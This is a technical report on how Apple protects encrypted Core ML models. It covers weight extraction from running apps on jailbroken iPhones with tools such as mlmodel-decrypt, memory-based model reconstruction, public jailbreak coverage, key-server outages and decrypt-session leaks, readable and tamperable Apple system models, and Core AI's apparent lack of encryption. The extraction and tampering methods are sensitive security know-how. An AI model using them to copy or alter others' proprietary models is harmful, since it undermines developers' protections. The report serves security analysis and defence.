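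But specialised processors often work best with weights in a different order or number format, so software has to read the plaintext and write a converted copy. The kernel can't discard this copy and recreate it from the encrypted file, as it can with the pager's pages, so the copy stays in memory until the software releases it. A loaded model may therefore have plaintext weights in both the mapped pages and the converted copy. This is an inference from how the hardware works, since the pager isn't involved after it supplies a page.

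The Neural Engine uses an isolated mode for Face ID. Running app models in that mode would not be enough to protect their weights, because this pager passes the plaintext through ordinary memory first. Apple would also have to decrypt the model inside the isolated area.

### The failure in CPU-only mode

One developer's problem provides some evidence of what Core ML does after the first load. *App cannot run encrypted model with CPU only* describes an app that used Vision, Apple's image analysis framework, with an option that restricts computation to the CPU. The encrypted model loaded but failed when the app tried to make a prediction. It worked with the option off, and an unencrypted version worked either way. The developer wanted the option on because the model's results were less accurate without it.

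Espresso, apparently the engine underneath Core ML, returned an error message that the input file could not be read as JSON, a common text format, because the data wasn't "in the correct format". A second message reported an error in "adding network".

The most likely explanation is that Core ML set up the network again for the CPU and this time opened the model's description as an ordinary file, where it would have found encrypted data instead of text. Another possibility is that Core ML released the decrypted mapping after the first setup and didn't recreate it. In either case, the mapping gives access to the plaintext, while the file on the phone stays encrypted even after the model has loaded. Software that opens the file normally gets unreadable data.

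The post is a single undated report, and the fault looks like a bug that Apple may have since fixed. It suggests that Apple had to adapt each part of Core ML that reads model files and had missed at least one. It isn't evidence that encrypted models in general can't run on a CPU.

### Versions compiled for a particular chip

Core ML can also prepare a version of a model for a phone's specific chip and keep it in storage so that later loads are faster. If the stored version contained readable weights, the owner of a jailbroken phone could copy them without reading the app's memory.

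If the decrypted model exists only in memory, as Apple promised in 2020, Core ML must either encrypt these stored versions or do without them for encrypted models. But the promise may not cover them, because the speakers were talking about the compiled model that the developer ships and didn't mention versions that the phone creates. The CPU-only failure is also a reason for some caution, since it suggests that one part of Core ML handled encrypted models incorrectly. A developer with a valuable model would do well to check what Core ML leaves in storage on a test phone, and to check again after major system updates.

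## Attempts to extract encrypted Core ML models on jailbroken iPhones

Pastuszak and a programmer known as lifr0m have each published an attempt to access encrypted Core ML models through an app while it was running. Pastuszak ran an encrypted model on chosen inputs and never obtained its weights, but lifr0m released a tool that recovers the whole decrypted model. Neither reports breaking the cipher or finding the key.

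### Using a model without copying it

After failing to get past FairPlay's obfuscated code, Pastuszak targeted the app instead. An app can use its encrypted model without handling the key, so someone who controls the app should be able to do the same. Pastuszak used a debugger and an instrumentation tool to trace a prediction through Core ML to the point where the app passes in its input. Pastuszak then called the prediction functions directly with other input values, and the model's predictions changed accordingly.

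FairPlay did not block the requests, because they came from inside the app's own process and the phone decrypts the model for any code that runs there.

Pastuszak calls the approach ugly but says it makes it possible to "use other people's encrypted CoreML models". The weights stay on the phone, so the attacker has no file to put into a competing app, convert for Android or train further. The attacker can query the model only while the original app is running with the debugger attached.

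Free use of a model is still valuable to an attacker. A company that keeps its model on a server can count requests, charge for them and block a customer who sends too many, but nobody counts requests to a model on a phone. If a model takes 20 milliseconds to label a photo, one phone can label about 4.3 million photos in a day. An attacker could train a new model on those labels without the original weights, though it would probably be less accurate than the original and training it would cost money. The attacker could also search privately for inputs that the model misclassifies.

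Pastuszak doesn't name the phone, the iOS version or the jailbreak, so it is hard to judge how widely the method works. Pastuszak also writes that nobody can decrypt the model without the original key, which is true of the encrypted files in the app package. But the phone had the key, and it must have decrypted the weights to make the predictions that Pastuszak triggered. Pastuszak doesn't report trying to read the decrypted weights from memory.

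### A tool that recovers the decrypted model

lifr0m's *mlmodel-decrypt*, a small open-source project on GitHub, is meant for exactly that step. It can't work on an app file alone. The app has to run on the phone, and the tool attaches to it.

According to lifr0m, running the app spares the tool's user from having to call the kernel's `mremap_encrypted` function. Core ML evidently makes that call while loading the model, and the tool collects the result.

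The tool is also the best available evidence of which process's memory holds the plaintext. If Core ML loaded encrypted models in a separate system process, attaching to the app would probably not be enough to recover them, so on the iOS version lifr0m used, the plaintext was almost certainly in the app's own memory.

That version was iOS 15.8.3, and lifr0m warns that decryption depends on particular versions of Apple's frameworks. The project's description doesn't include a list of apps, a count of models, a success rate or a comparison of a recovered model's predictions with the original's. One programmer's description is weak evidence by itself, but the code is public, and the result is what one would expect from the design of Apple's kernel.

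iOS 15.8.3 is a late update for old phones. In iClarified's *iPhone Jailbreak Guide* (2026), the only iPhones listed with the 15.8 series are the iPhone 6s, the iPhone 7 and the first iPhone SE. Apple made all of them before it added a Neural Engine to its chips, so lifr0m's test can't have covered a model running on that hardware. This probably makes little difference, because the plaintext weights pass through ordinary memory first.

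A more serious limitation is that a tool like this depends on internal parts of Core ML that Apple doesn't document and can rearrange in any update. Someone then has to study the new version and adapt the tool. Until that happens, the tool may be useless to an attacker who lacks the skills to adapt it. A skilled attacker loses some time, but if they publish the adapted version, others can use it too.

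### Why a stronger cipher wouldn't help

Reading the model from memory bypasses AES-128 without weakening it, because Apple's software has already decrypted the weights. Trying every possible key would take about ten billion billion years on a computer that tested a trillion keys per second.

Apple could therefore switch to 256-bit keys, or to a different cipher altogether, without making this attack any harder.

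### Rebuilding models from copies of memory

Reading memory produces a lot of bytes, and turning them into a model can take considerable work. *AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) describes this work in detail for ordinary PCs, with the aim of helping accident investigators. If a self-driving car keeps training its model on the road, the manufacturer's copy no longer matches the model that was driving at the time of a crash, and the only accurate copy may be in the car's memory.

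Their tool reconstructs a neural network from copies of a computer's main memory and the memory on its graphics card. The researchers tested five networks in three versions each of TensorFlow and PyTorch, two popular toolkits for building neural networks, for a total of 30 models. The largest had 94.6 million weights. They ran each model on a Linux PC with an Nvidia graphics card and copied the memory within two minutes of its last predictions.

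The tool recovered every layer and every weight of all 30 models. Each rebuilt model had the same accuracy as the original when run on a second computer. The largest TensorFlow network, for instance, scored 97.3 percent on pictures of traffic signs both before and after recovery. Recovery took between 74 seconds and almost six hours. PyTorch models were much quicker to recover because PyTorch links its layer descriptions more directly to the weights.

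The main difficulty was finding the right numbers. The graphics card's memory held the weights as plain runs of numbers, with nothing to mark where one layer ended and the next began. The toolkit kept a description of each layer in main memory, including the shape of its grid of weights and their address. One of the networks, for example, begins with a layer whose weights form a 3 × 3 × 3 × 32 grid, or 864 numbers. By combining the layer's description with the contents of the graphics card's memory, the tool could pick out those 864 numbers and arrange them in the correct grid.

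Memory can contain old blocks of weights that have the correct size and shape, because a program may not overwrite a block when it finishes with it. In one TensorFlow test, the tool found and rejected 849 blocks that were out of date or damaged. Once it had the correct weights for every layer, it created an empty network with the same structure and loaded the weights into it.

Oygenblik and colleagues didn't test Core ML or any phone, and the toolkit versions they used date from 2020 to 2022. Their study is evidence that complete models can survive in memory in recoverable form, but it doesn't show how often extraction would succeed on iPhones. The researchers had to describe three to five more data structures to their tool for each additional toolkit version, which is a milder form of the problem that lifr0m has with Apple's frameworks. They could read the source code of TensorFlow and PyTorch,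 but Core ML's is secret, so an attacker would have to reverse-engineer its data structures.

The researchers expect secure hardware to help protect models because it can prevent an investigator from copying the memory. If someone did manage to copy the protected memory, they say, their tool would work on it as usual.

### From decrypted files to a usable copy

An attacker on an iPhone can probably avoid most of this searching, because the decrypted pages appear at the mapped addresses in the same order as in the file. Reading the whole mapping therefore gives the attacker the complete weights file. The attacker would need the harder kind of reconstruction only if they had just the converted weights that the graphics processor or Neural Engine uses.

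A plain snapshot of memory may have gaps where the kernel hasn't yet decrypted a page or has already discarded it. The attacker also needs the file that describes the network's layers.

An attacker who wants to run the model in another iPhone app may only need the complete, decrypted compiled folder, which they can reuse like any unencrypted model. To retrain the model or move it to Android, they have to convert it into a format that other software can read. Agyemang and colleagues did this for models from Apple's operating systems, and lifr0m built a converter into mlmodel-decrypt that turns a compiled model back into either of the formats that developers start with.

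Even a perfect copy of a model produces bad results if its input is in the wrong form. An app may crop a photo, change the order of its colours or rescale its brightness before passing it to the model. The model file describes the input it expects, but not all of this preparation. Oygenblik and colleagues' tool recovers an input from memory along with the model, so that an investigator can see the input's format. On a phone, an attacker could learn the format by watching the running app. They could also give the copy and the original the same inputs and compare the results, since Pastuszak's method lets them choose the original's inputs.

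### Which iPhones people can jailbreak

Extraction from a running app normally requires a jailbroken phone, and public jailbreaks cover an odd mixture of models. iClarified updated its list on 7 August 2026, before Apple released iOS 27 and the iPhone 18:

| iPhone | Newest iOS version with a public jailbreak |
|---|---|
| 6s, 7, SE (first generation) | 15.8.8 |
| 8, X | 16.7.16 |
| XR, XS | 18.7.1 |
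| 11, SE (second generation) | 26.0.1 |
| 12 to 15, SE (third generation) | 17.3.1 |
| 16, 17 | None |

The entry for the iPhone 11 was new that day. Lars Fröder had just released version 3.0 of Dopamine, a jailbreak for many iPhones and iPads. According to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Gets First Jailbreak Thanks to Dopamine* (2026), iOS 26 had been out for 326 days without a jailbreak. Dopamine supports only the first two versions of iOS 26, 26.0 and 26.0.1, and only on devices with Apple's A12 and A13 chips, which date from 2018 and 2019.

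An attacker who needs an iPhone 15 with iOS 17.3.1, a version from early 2024, has to find one still running it. Apple stops approving old versions for installation, so going back to one is typically impossible, according to iClarified.

The iPhone 8 and iPhone X are easier targets because their A11 chip has a flaw in its boot code, the first program that runs when the phone starts. Apple builds this code into the chip and can't change it with a software update, so these phones remain open to jailbreaking even when fully updated. In June 2026, researchers at Paradigm Shift published details of a similar flaw in the A12 and A13 chips (Mendes, 2026, *New unpatchable exploit targets Apple devices with A12 and A13 chips*). In August, iClarified still described the exploit as a proof of concept that nobody had turned into a complete jailbreak.

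Specialists can jailbreak much newer phones. In October 2026, the security team Calif demonstrated a jailbreak of the iPhone 18 Pro on iOS 27.0.1 at the Hexacon conference in Paris. WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026) describes it as the first jailbreak of current Apple hardware since iOS 9 that survives a restart. Later that month, GadgetBond's *iPhone Duo jailbroken just hours after release* (2026) reported that Calif had jailbroken the iPhone Duo on its launch day, again without releasing a tool.

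On 3 November, Calif showed an attack on an iPhone 18 Pro in Lockdown Mode, Apple's extra protection for journalists, politicians and other likely targets. Rechsteiner (2026), in *Blockierungsmodus geknackt*, explains that the attack started with a PDF file on a phone running a version of iOS older than 27.2, and that the phone was still compromised after an update to 27.2. Calif expects that update to close most of the flaws behind its October jailbreak. It was unclear whether the November attack would also work on a phone already running iOS 27.2. Calif planned to report the flaws to Apple and had no plans to release a public tool.

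In November 2026, a few experts could take control of the newest iPhones, but an ordinary competitor with a downloaded tool could not. The experts may be getting faster. Rechsteiner mentions a talk in which Calif reportedly said it had access to an unreleased OpenAI model for cybersecurity. The team could reportedly use it to build, within a few hours, attacks that need at most one tap from the victim.

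All customers receive the same encrypted model, so the security of the newest iPhones gives the model's owner only limited protection. An attacker needs just one phone that they can jailbreak and that the app still supports. If the app works on iOS 16, an old iPhone X is enough.

Developers can make this harder by requiring a newer version of iOS. An app that requires iOS 27 won't run on any combination of phone and iOS version in the table. However, this requirement also excludes customers with older phones, and it doesn't protect a model that the developer already shipped in an earlier version of the app. With an intermediate requirement, the attacker's tools may be the main obstacle. For example, a jailbroken iPhone 11 can run an app that requires iOS 26, but lifr0m tested mlmodel-decrypt on a version of iOS 15, so someone would probably have to adapt it.

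### Virtual iPhones and Macs

Cellebrite's *iOS 27 Is Here* advertises virtual iPhones from Corellium, which exist only as software and give security testers full control of iOS 27 without a jailbreak. Cellebrite makes no claim about encrypted Core ML models. There is reason to doubt that they would load on a virtual iPhone, because the phone has to get the model's key through FairPlay, which Apple has little reason to support on virtual hardware. Even Apple's iPhone simulator apparently can't decrypt models.

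A Mac is more promising for an attacker. Its owner has administrator rights from the start and can turn off some system protections with Apple's own tools. Macs with Apple chips can run many iPhone apps, and at least some of them can load encrypted Core ML models. However, Siguza's UnFairPlay, which called `mremap_encrypted` directly, no longer works on current macOS versions.

lifr0m writes that mlmodel-decrypt works on "any MacOS version" because its user doesn't have to make that call. This could mean that the tool recovers models from apps running on a Mac. It could also mean only that any Mac can control the tool while the app runs on an iPhone. The setup instructions are for iOS, and so is the one test that lifr0m mentions.

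It is also uncertain whether FairPlay still decrypts a model after a Mac's owner has turned off the protections that keep debugging tools out of other people's apps. If it does not, the attacker has to get around those protections while they are on, which removes much of the Mac's advantage over a jailbroken phone. For now, developers can avoid the question by using the App Store option not to offer their iPhone app on Macs.

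## The July 2025 key outage and other failures of encrypted Core ML models

Encrypted Core ML models sometimes fail to load for ordinary customers. Developers on Apple's forum have reported two recurring faults, one on Apple's key server and one on the phone, along with several setups in which encrypted models don't load at all. Forum posts can't show how common these failures are, because developers whose apps work have no reason to post. But many of the posts include error logs or test programs, and a few have answers from Apple staff.

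### What happened in July 2025

In July 2025, apps that had been working suddenly couldn't get their model keys. The developer who started the thread *ML models failed to decrypt and load* had followed Apple's instructions and changed no code, but users of the published app began getting an error that the key fetch had failed because of "No records found". The developer's test builds failed the same way. Another team replied that all its production users had hit the error the day before, but that models were now loading again.

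Core ML's error message ended with advice to check the team ID, but that advice did not help. In *Reply to coreml Fetching decryption key from server failed*, a developer who had already generated new keys still got an error, this time about a missing database zone. Another developer there renewed a key and found that it had "expired" again the next day. These failures suggest that the age of the old keys was not the only problem.

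The team that recovered suspected a temporary fault in Apple's key distribution service. This is a good inference because several teams had the same trouble in the same month, they had little in common except Apple's server, and at least one recovered without reporting any change to its app.

The recovery also suggests that Apple hadn't lost the keys. The published apps still contained models encrypted with the original keys, so phones could load them again only if Apple still had those keys. A permanent loss would have been much worse, because although the developer has a copy of the key, neither Apple's 2020 talk nor its current instructions describe a way to supply that copy to customers' phones.

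Apple does not appear to have commented on the outage. IsDown's *Apple Developer CloudKit Console Status*, which tracks Apple's own status reports, lists no 2025 incidents for the web tool that manages CloudKit databases. This is weak evidence against an outage, because the tool could have worked while key requests failed. Apple's status page also misses some faults. 9to5Mac's *Apple verification server issue breaking local app installation for developers* describes several hours of widespread failures on another Apple server while the page listed no problem.

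In an earlier failure, in October 2022, a developer's published app stopped working when the key server began returning status code 503 (service temporarily unavailable). The app worked without encryption, but the developer wasn't willing to publish it that way, and the problem still occurred intermittently in March 2023. The phone in *Fetching decryption key from server failed* received the same code in May 2023, with an instruction to try again in 35 seconds. Its owner deleted the app and restarted the phone, but neither helped.

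### Who should have been affected

If phones never fetch the same key twice, as Apple said in 2020, a one-day outage should affect only phones that don't have the key yet. These are the phones of new customers, people who have just bought a new phone, and people whose latest app update included a model with a new key. People who delete and reinstall the app may also be affected, but Apple hasn't said whether the stored key survives deletion.

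For an app with a million users and 3,000 new installations a day, that would mean roughly 3,000 failures, or 0.3 percent of users. The team that replied in July 2025 reported a failure for *all* users.

The team may have based "all users" on error reports. Every phone that tried to fetch a key would have failed and produced a report, while phones with a stored key would have kept working and produced none.

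The other explanation is that phones contact the server more often than Apple said. The first developer's local failures are weak evidence for this, because a phone used for testing has usually loaded the model many times. However, the phone may treat a new test build as a new app, or the developer may have been using a device that had not loaded the model before.

A developer could test whether a phone will need the server again for a particular app by loading the model once, disconnecting the phone from the network and opening the app every day for a few weeks. No developer in these threads reports having tried this. Until someone does, it is safer to assume that the phone may need the server again.

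### Error -42905

The other recurring fault occurs on the phone. Core ML fails to set up decryption, returns error -42905, and keeps failing, often until the user restarts the phone. Developers reported it as early as April 2021 and were still reporting it in June 2026.

The most useful test is in *CoreML model decryption fails after repeatedly loading the same model (iOS)*, from June 2022. A developer wrote a small program that repeatedly loaded one encrypted model. Just after a restart, 99 loads succeeded and the hundredth failed. In the accepted answer, someone evidently from Apple wrote that this was expected: "We limit the number of active decrypt sessions for every app." The program kept every copy of the model in memory, and each copy kept a session open. The error went away when the developer released each copy before loading the next.

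A limit on sessions doesn't explain why the program managed fewer loads each time it ran again without a restart, in one case only a single load. The developer had written the program to crash at the first failure. If the system had closed all of the program's sessions after each crash, the next run should have reached 99 loads again. Some sessions apparently stayed open after the program crashed.

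Programmers call it a leak when software reserves something and never gives it back, as here. *Encrypted CoreML model load failed with error*, a 2026 forum post, reports more evidence of one. Repeatedly loading and unloading a model within one run of the app caused no trouble, but the error appeared after a few hundred rounds of launching the app, loading the model and force-closing the app. The error went away when the app released the model as it closed, and came back when the developer killed the app from Xcode, which gives the app no guaranteed chance to release anything. The post quotes an earlier forum reply that also attributed the error to "a leak in the system".

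If every kill leaked one session and the limit were still 99, the error would have appeared after about a hundred rounds, but it took a few hundred. Only some kills may leak a session, or Apple may have raised the limit since 2022.

The app in *CoreML fails to decrypt a model* (2021) had ten encrypted models and failed after being opened six or seven times. If it loaded all ten each time, it had made 60 or 70 loads, which would fit a limit of about a hundred if the phone had already leaked some sessions. The models loaded again after about ten hours, and the system may have cleaned up the abandoned sessions in that time. Because of this recovery, the developer suspected that the iPhone had been blocking the app for suspicious behaviour. That was a reasonable suspicion, since someone trying to extract a model would also launch the app many times, but a deliberate block wouldn't explain why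 releasing the model properly prevents the error. In *Reply to CoreML fails to decrypt a model* (2021), another developer cleared the error immediately by restarting the phone.

Developers can reduce the leak but can't stop it. In *Reply to CoreML model load failed with this error*, a developer whose model took about ten seconds to load asked Apple in November 2023, and again in February 2024, whether loading it at launch and keeping it until the user left the app counted as a leak. Judging by the 2022 answer, keeping one copy loaded should be harmless, because it uses one session. But the app still has to release the model at the end, and developers can't rely on the clean-up code running if iOS kills the app to free memory, or if the app crashes or hangs.

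The people who use an app most often are therefore the most likely to get the error. Someone who opens an app ten times a day and force-closes it each time reaches 300 launches in a month. An app with several encrypted models could fail much sooner.

### Macs, the simulator and frameworks

*Core ML model decryption on Intel chips* reports that an encrypted model didn't work on an Intel MacBook Air running macOS 14.7.6. The developer could find nothing in Apple's documentation about Intel support, and Apple's current instructions for encrypting a model don't mention any restriction on Intel Macs. An app for both Intel and Apple silicon Macs could include an unencrypted copy of the model for Intel machines, but anyone could then extract that copy from the app.

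Encrypted models also fail on Macs with System Integrity Protection turned off. Tsai's *iOS Apps on Mac Require System Integrity Protection* reports that turning off the protection on a Mac with an Apple chip also turns off support for FairPlay, which is probably why the models fail. In *CoreML SIP error should be more explicit*, a developer who got only the number -42187 and a message that the key request had failed asked Apple to name the cause in the message. Quinn, the Apple support engineer, called the request reasonable and suggested filing it officially.

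An attacker on a Mac therefore can't read the weights by turning off the protection. The same rule also shuts out customers who have turned it off for other reasons, a group one developer put at 1 to 2 percent of an app's users.

The iPhone simulator can't decrypt models, which also makes testing less reliable. Unencrypted test builds, like those in *Reply to Local CoreML Model Encryption in Simulator*, never fetch a key or decrypt anything, so tests on them can't catch these failures. To find them before customers do, a developer has to run the release version on a real phone, including once with the network off.

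Putting an encrypted model inside a framework can also stop it from loading. *Encrypted CoreML model load fails with vague error* describes an error that appeared in one developer's main app but not in a demo app with the same loading code. Developers found workarounds for it. *Bundle encrypted CoreML model within a third-party framework* describes a harder problem. A developer wanted to license a framework containing an encrypted model to other companies, and asked whether the key had to belong to the framework's maker or to the company whose app was running.

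Pastuszak found that the key request includes a team ID, which suggests that it matters which company the key belongs to. If the phone sends the ID of the company that made the app, Apple's server won't find a key that belongs to the framework's maker. The customer would then have to generate the key and encrypt the model, so the seller would have to hand over the unencrypted original. Companies that sell models to app developers should test this before they rely on Apple's encryption.

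Sometimes an encrypted model loads but gives different predictions from the unencrypted version. *coreml uses xcrun command to compile encrypted model* describes a model that worked correctly on iOS 16. On iOS 15, its predictions were slightly off, and the phone logged an error that it could not read one of the model's files. The file was in a cache folder that apparently belongs to the Neural Engine's system software. Perhaps that software found encrypted data where it expected text, and Core ML ran the model on another processor, where rounding differs. An app can easily miss this fault because it still gets a prediction.

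### Planning for a model that won't load

In Apple's 2020 demonstration, the app responded to a failed key fetch by telling the user to connect to the network or try again later. During the July 2025 outage, that message would have led users to check a connection that was working. Developers can write more accurate messages because the two main faults have different error codes in the logs from these posts. Core ML used code 8 when it couldn't fetch the key, in which case waiting may help, and code 9 when it couldn't set up decryption, in which case restarting the phone may help.

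Apple also showed an app that used its built-in model whenever a newer one failed to download. This doesn't help in a key outage if the built-in model is also encrypted, because its key comes from the same server. A fallback has to work without Apple's key. It could be a smaller, unencrypted model that the company would accept having copied, or a copy of the full model on the company's own server, although the user's data would then have to leave the phone. Some apps can switch off the feature for a day, but an app that only applies a model to photos would have little left to offer.

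An app that loads all its encrypted models at first launch to get the keys early should then release the ones it doesn't need yet, because each loaded model uses one of a limited number of decrypt sessions.

Developers must also decide how often to change keys. If an update uses the old key, phones that have stored it shouldn't need to contact Apple's server, but one leaked key then exposes several versions of the model. A new key limits that damage but makes every customer's phone contact Apple after the update, so an outage that week could affect the whole user base. Releasing the update gradually reduces that risk.

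Trouble elsewhere in iCloud can also affect Apple's key service, because phones appear to get their model keys through CloudKit. In a forum thread called *CloudKit*, a developer reported that all CloudKit requests were failing, and later attributed this to an outage of iCloud accounts. Nobody in the thread mentioned encrypted models. On 17 November 2026, an "internal update" at Apple caused outages of iCloud accounts and other services. *Apple and Other Outages* (Tsai, 2026) reports that some developer services stayed down for about five hours after Apple had largely fixed the rest. There is no sign that the model key service was among them.

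A company with its own key server has outages too, but its engineers can look for the fault and repair it. When Apple's service fails, developers can only wait or publish an update with an unencrypted model. Such an update would restore the feature, but anyone who downloaded it could keep the readable model permanently. In July 2025, the outage might well have ended before Apple approved the update.

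## Apple models that ship unencrypted, and the Core AI framework

Apple leaves many of the models in its own operating systems unencrypted. They need no key, so an outage like the one in July 2025 can't stop them from loading, but anyone with the files can read the weights. Core AI, Apple's newer framework for neural networks, doesn't appear to offer app developers any encryption. A company that moves an encrypted model from Core ML to Core AI could lose that protection.

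### The models in Apple's operating systems

Agyemang and colleagues collected 1,137 Core ML artifacts for *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*. They use "artifact" to mean a single model file, a compiled folder or a loose file of weights. Apple uses these models to filter text messages, predict when to finish charging a battery, rank suggestions and recognise the phrase that wakes Siri.

More than half of the collection, 644 artifacts, came from system images for iPhones, iPads, Macs and the Apple TV. Anyone can download these images, so reading the models in them doesn't require a jailbroken phone. Another 30 artifacts came from an iPhone X. The other 463 came from a jailbroken virtual iPhone running iOS 26.1, which also had models that a phone downloads after setup.

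The total includes many copies of the same model. For example, all 22 single-file models from the iPad image were identical to the iPhone's. The researchers also counted distinct model files on the virtual iPhone and found 320.

The collection contains only Apple's own models. The researchers didn't examine other companies' apps, so their results provide no evidence of how well Core ML encryption protects a developer's model.

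### Counting readable weights

The researchers found learned parameters in plaintext in 368 of the 1,137 artifacts. For a compiled model, their program sampled up to 64 KiB of each weights file and read the sample as 32-bit floating-point numbers. It accepted the file as plaintext if at least 95 percent of the values were finite and their standard deviation was below a million.

Encrypted data would fail the second condition, because random 32-bit patterns include numbers as large as 10^38, so the program is unlikely to have misclassified an encrypted file as readable. The first condition alone would not exclude encrypted data, because about 99.6 percent of random 32-bit patterns are finite numbers.

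It could, however, accept a sample with no useful weights, because a long run of zeros meets both conditions. Of the 281 weights files that passed, 43 did so only because all the sampled values were the same. Excluding them reduces the count to 238 and the readable data from about 370 MiB to 177 MiB. Agyemang and colleagues report both counts but give no corrected figure for the 368 artifacts.

The other 769 artifacts aren't necessarily encrypted. Some contain 8-bit or 16-bit weights, which a test for 32-bit numbers can miss but someone who knows the format can read just as easily. The program recognised no encryption in any of the formats it examined. The researchers therefore call 368 a lower bound, although the true figure could also be somewhat lower because of the 43 doubtful files.

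Apple hasn't explained why it leaves these models readable. One possible reason is that Core ML needs a network connection the first time it loads an encrypted model, and a phone has to manage its battery even if it has never been online.

Apple has encrypted some of its other AI files. According to a short summary of BlueFalconHD's *Decrypted Generative Model Safety Files for Apple Intelligence*, the project covers decrypted safety files for Apple's generative models and explains how to retrieve a key. Before that, Willison (2024) reported in *macOS 15.1 Beta 1* that a Reddit user had found what looked like Apple Intelligence's prompts, the written instructions for its language model, in a folder on a Mac.

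### Turning compiled folders back into working models

Agyemang and colleagues tried to get compiled models to run in standard desktop tools. They recovered each network's program text and weights, rewrote the text in the form coremltools expects, and ran a test prediction. Of the 855 compiled models they examined, 155 passed this test. Another 566 had no program text of this kind but worked in Apple's runtime without conversion.

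A model passed if it produced a prediction, which might still differ from the one it would produce on a phone. The researchers assumed the two would match.

With readable copies of the models, researchers could run about 82,000 predictions, nearly all on deliberately altered inputs. One filter for text messages in Indian English classified all 20 sample messages correctly, but inserting invisible characters changed its answer for 13 of them. Twenty messages are too few to estimate how often this would work on real spam.

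### Secrecy and integrity

Encryption stops people from reading a model's weights. Preventing changes to the weights, usually called integrity protection, is a separate task that can be done even when everyone can read the files. Software can check a file against a signature or a hash (a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents) and refuse to load the file if they don't match.

Apple protects the integrity of its system files as a group by signing the whole system volume, and the phone checks the signature when it starts. Agyemang and colleagues tested whether anything checks a model's weights after startup.

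On the jailbroken virtual iPhone, they overwrote four weights (16 bytes) in the 208-byte weights file of a model that helps choose how to present suggestions. The model had favoured grouping events together. After the edit, it favoured showing the most recent event for seven of eight test inputs and was evenly split on the eighth. In another model, which predicts whether the user will engage with a widget, a 64-byte edit changed the prediction from no to yes for every test input.

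Core ML loaded both altered models without an error, and the researchers found no checksum or signature on the individual files. However, they loaded the models themselves and didn't observe an Apple feature acting on a changed prediction.

The attacker needs administrator rights and must also suspend the seal, which only a jailbroken phone allows. In the test, restarting the phone restored the original predictions. The researchers expect that an attacker who controls how the phone starts could make the change permanent. They recommend checking a hash of each model file when it loads, which would have caught all of their edits. An attacker with that much control might disable the check too, but that would take more work.

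Encrypting these models would not have provided the same protection. With cipher block chaining, for example, someone without the key can still alter the encrypted file. The altered file decrypts to partly scrambled weights, which software may load unless it has another way to detect the damage. The owner of a jailbroken phone can also change the weights in memory after the phone decrypts the model.

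Many app developers worry less about tampering than about copying, because a customer who damages the photo filter on their own phone harms nobody else. Tampering becomes important when other people rely on the model's answer, as with an app that estimates the user's age or looks for signs of fraud.

The researchers reported three problems to Apple: a hand-gesture model that crashes any app that loads it, internal build identifiers in model files, and an internal storage address. Apple reproduced the crash but replied that "it only crashes your own application process". It declined all three reports because none of the problems crossed a security boundary, and the researchers agreed.

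They chose not to report the missing integrity check, because exploiting it requires full control of the device. None of the three reports covered readable weights either, so Apple's reply doesn't show whether the company considers them a problem.

### Core AI and its model format

In June 2026, Apple announced Core AI, a framework for running custom models on its devices. It arrived with iOS 27 and the other operating systems of that generation. Apple's introductory talk *Meet Core AI* (2026) describes it as the software that already runs Apple Intelligence on the device.

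InfoQ's *Apple Launches Core AI for Apple-Silicon Optimized On-Device Generative AI* calls Core AI "the official successor to Core ML", though Apple describes a slightly narrower role. In Apple's *Coding Intelligence, Machine Learning & AI Group Lab* (2026), a developer Q&A, an Apple engineer said that everyone working with neural networks should use Core AI, while Core ML would remain for decision trees and other traditional models.

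Existing neural networks still run in Core ML. Ultralytics, which makes the YOLO image-recognition models, supports Core AI but keeps Core ML as the default in its iPhone software.

A Core AI model is a folder whose name ends in .aimodel. In the small model that Ultralytics' *Apple Core AI Export* describes, the folder contains a 9.9 MB file with the network's program and weights, a 32-byte hash of the program, and a file of descriptive data. When Ultralytics removed the hash, the model still loaded and made predictions as before. Ultralytics doesn't report changing the weights while leaving the hash in place, so it isn't clear whether Core AI would detect such a change.

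Apple calls the .aimodel in an app "a source representation of the model", so a copied .aimodel is probably more useful to an attacker than a compiled Core ML model. Fritz AI had to work out Core ML's compiled format by hand, but Apple publishes a tool, described in *Compressing Core AI Models*, that can open an .aimodel, compress its weights and save the result. *AIModelAsset* documents another interface that lets software list a model's functions, inputs and outputs without running it.

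Developers can instead partly compile the model for particular chips and ship the result (.aimodelc). Its contents may be harder to interpret, but an attacker may be able to copy the whole file into another app, as with an unencrypted Core ML model. Core AI loads .aimodel and .aimodelc files through the same call.

According to a post on Apple's Core AI forum, compiling in advance works only for the A17 Pro, the M1 and newer chips, although iOS 27 runs on phones as old as the iPhone 11. An app that supports those older phones still has to supply the .aimodel, not just the compiled version.

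### Specialized copies on the phone

Before a phone can run an .aimodel, Core AI adapts the model to that phone, which Apple calls specialization. Core AI first divides the network into parts and plans how to compute them. It then generates code for the processors the model will use (the CPU, GPU or Neural Engine, or a combination) and caches the result for later loads.

On a Mac with an M4 chip, Ultralytics' small model took about half a second to load and run the first time, and 74 milliseconds in a later run. Large models take much longer. A team that moved an image generator from Core ML to Core AI reported on Apple's forum that the generator's first launch on a Mac took about 650 seconds.

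A model may also need protection in the cache. In *Specialized models across OS updates*, a developer mentions Apple's advice that an app can save space by deleting the .aimodel after specialization and keeping the cached version. The cached version must then contain the weights in some form, or the model couldn't run.

An Apple engineer replied that the cached version lacks the information needed to specialize the model again, and that it works only with the exact operating system version that produced it. A thief would therefore prefer the original .aimodel. A thief with only the cached version might still extract the weights, but would probably have to work out an undocumented format first.

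Other companies' apps can't normally read the cache, though the owner of a jailbroken phone can. Apple's *AIModelCache* describes a separate cache for each app, with an option to share one across an app group. Gubarenko explains in *WWDC26* that an app group is for apps from the same developer.

An app can delete its cache entries, but the team with the image generator found that a separate store of Neural Engine programs on iOS survived both the delete command and the removal of the app. If that store also contains weights, a model could stay on a customer's phone after the app is gone. The team also found a related fault in the cache for precompiled models. After an update that changed only the weights, the phone silently kept running the old ones. These are one team's findings on version 27.0.1, and Apple may since have fixed the faults.

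### Whether Core AI can encrypt a model

Apple's main documentation for Core AI describes no way to encrypt a model. *Core AI*, Apple's index to the framework, covers running models, specialization, caching, debugging and errors. None of the calls for loading models, inspecting model files or managing the cache takes a key or decrypts anything. *Meet Core AI*, the overview *Getting started with Core AI* and Apple's talk *Integrate on-device AI models into your app using Core AI* don't mention encryption either, though the talk covers how to deliver a model to customers.

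Developers don't seem to have asked much about encryption, and none of the threads in Apple's *Core AI Q&A* are about it. One reason may be that Apple promotes Core AI with open models such as Qwen and SAM 3, whose weights anyone can download. A company that has trained such a model further on its own data has more to lose if someone copies the weights.

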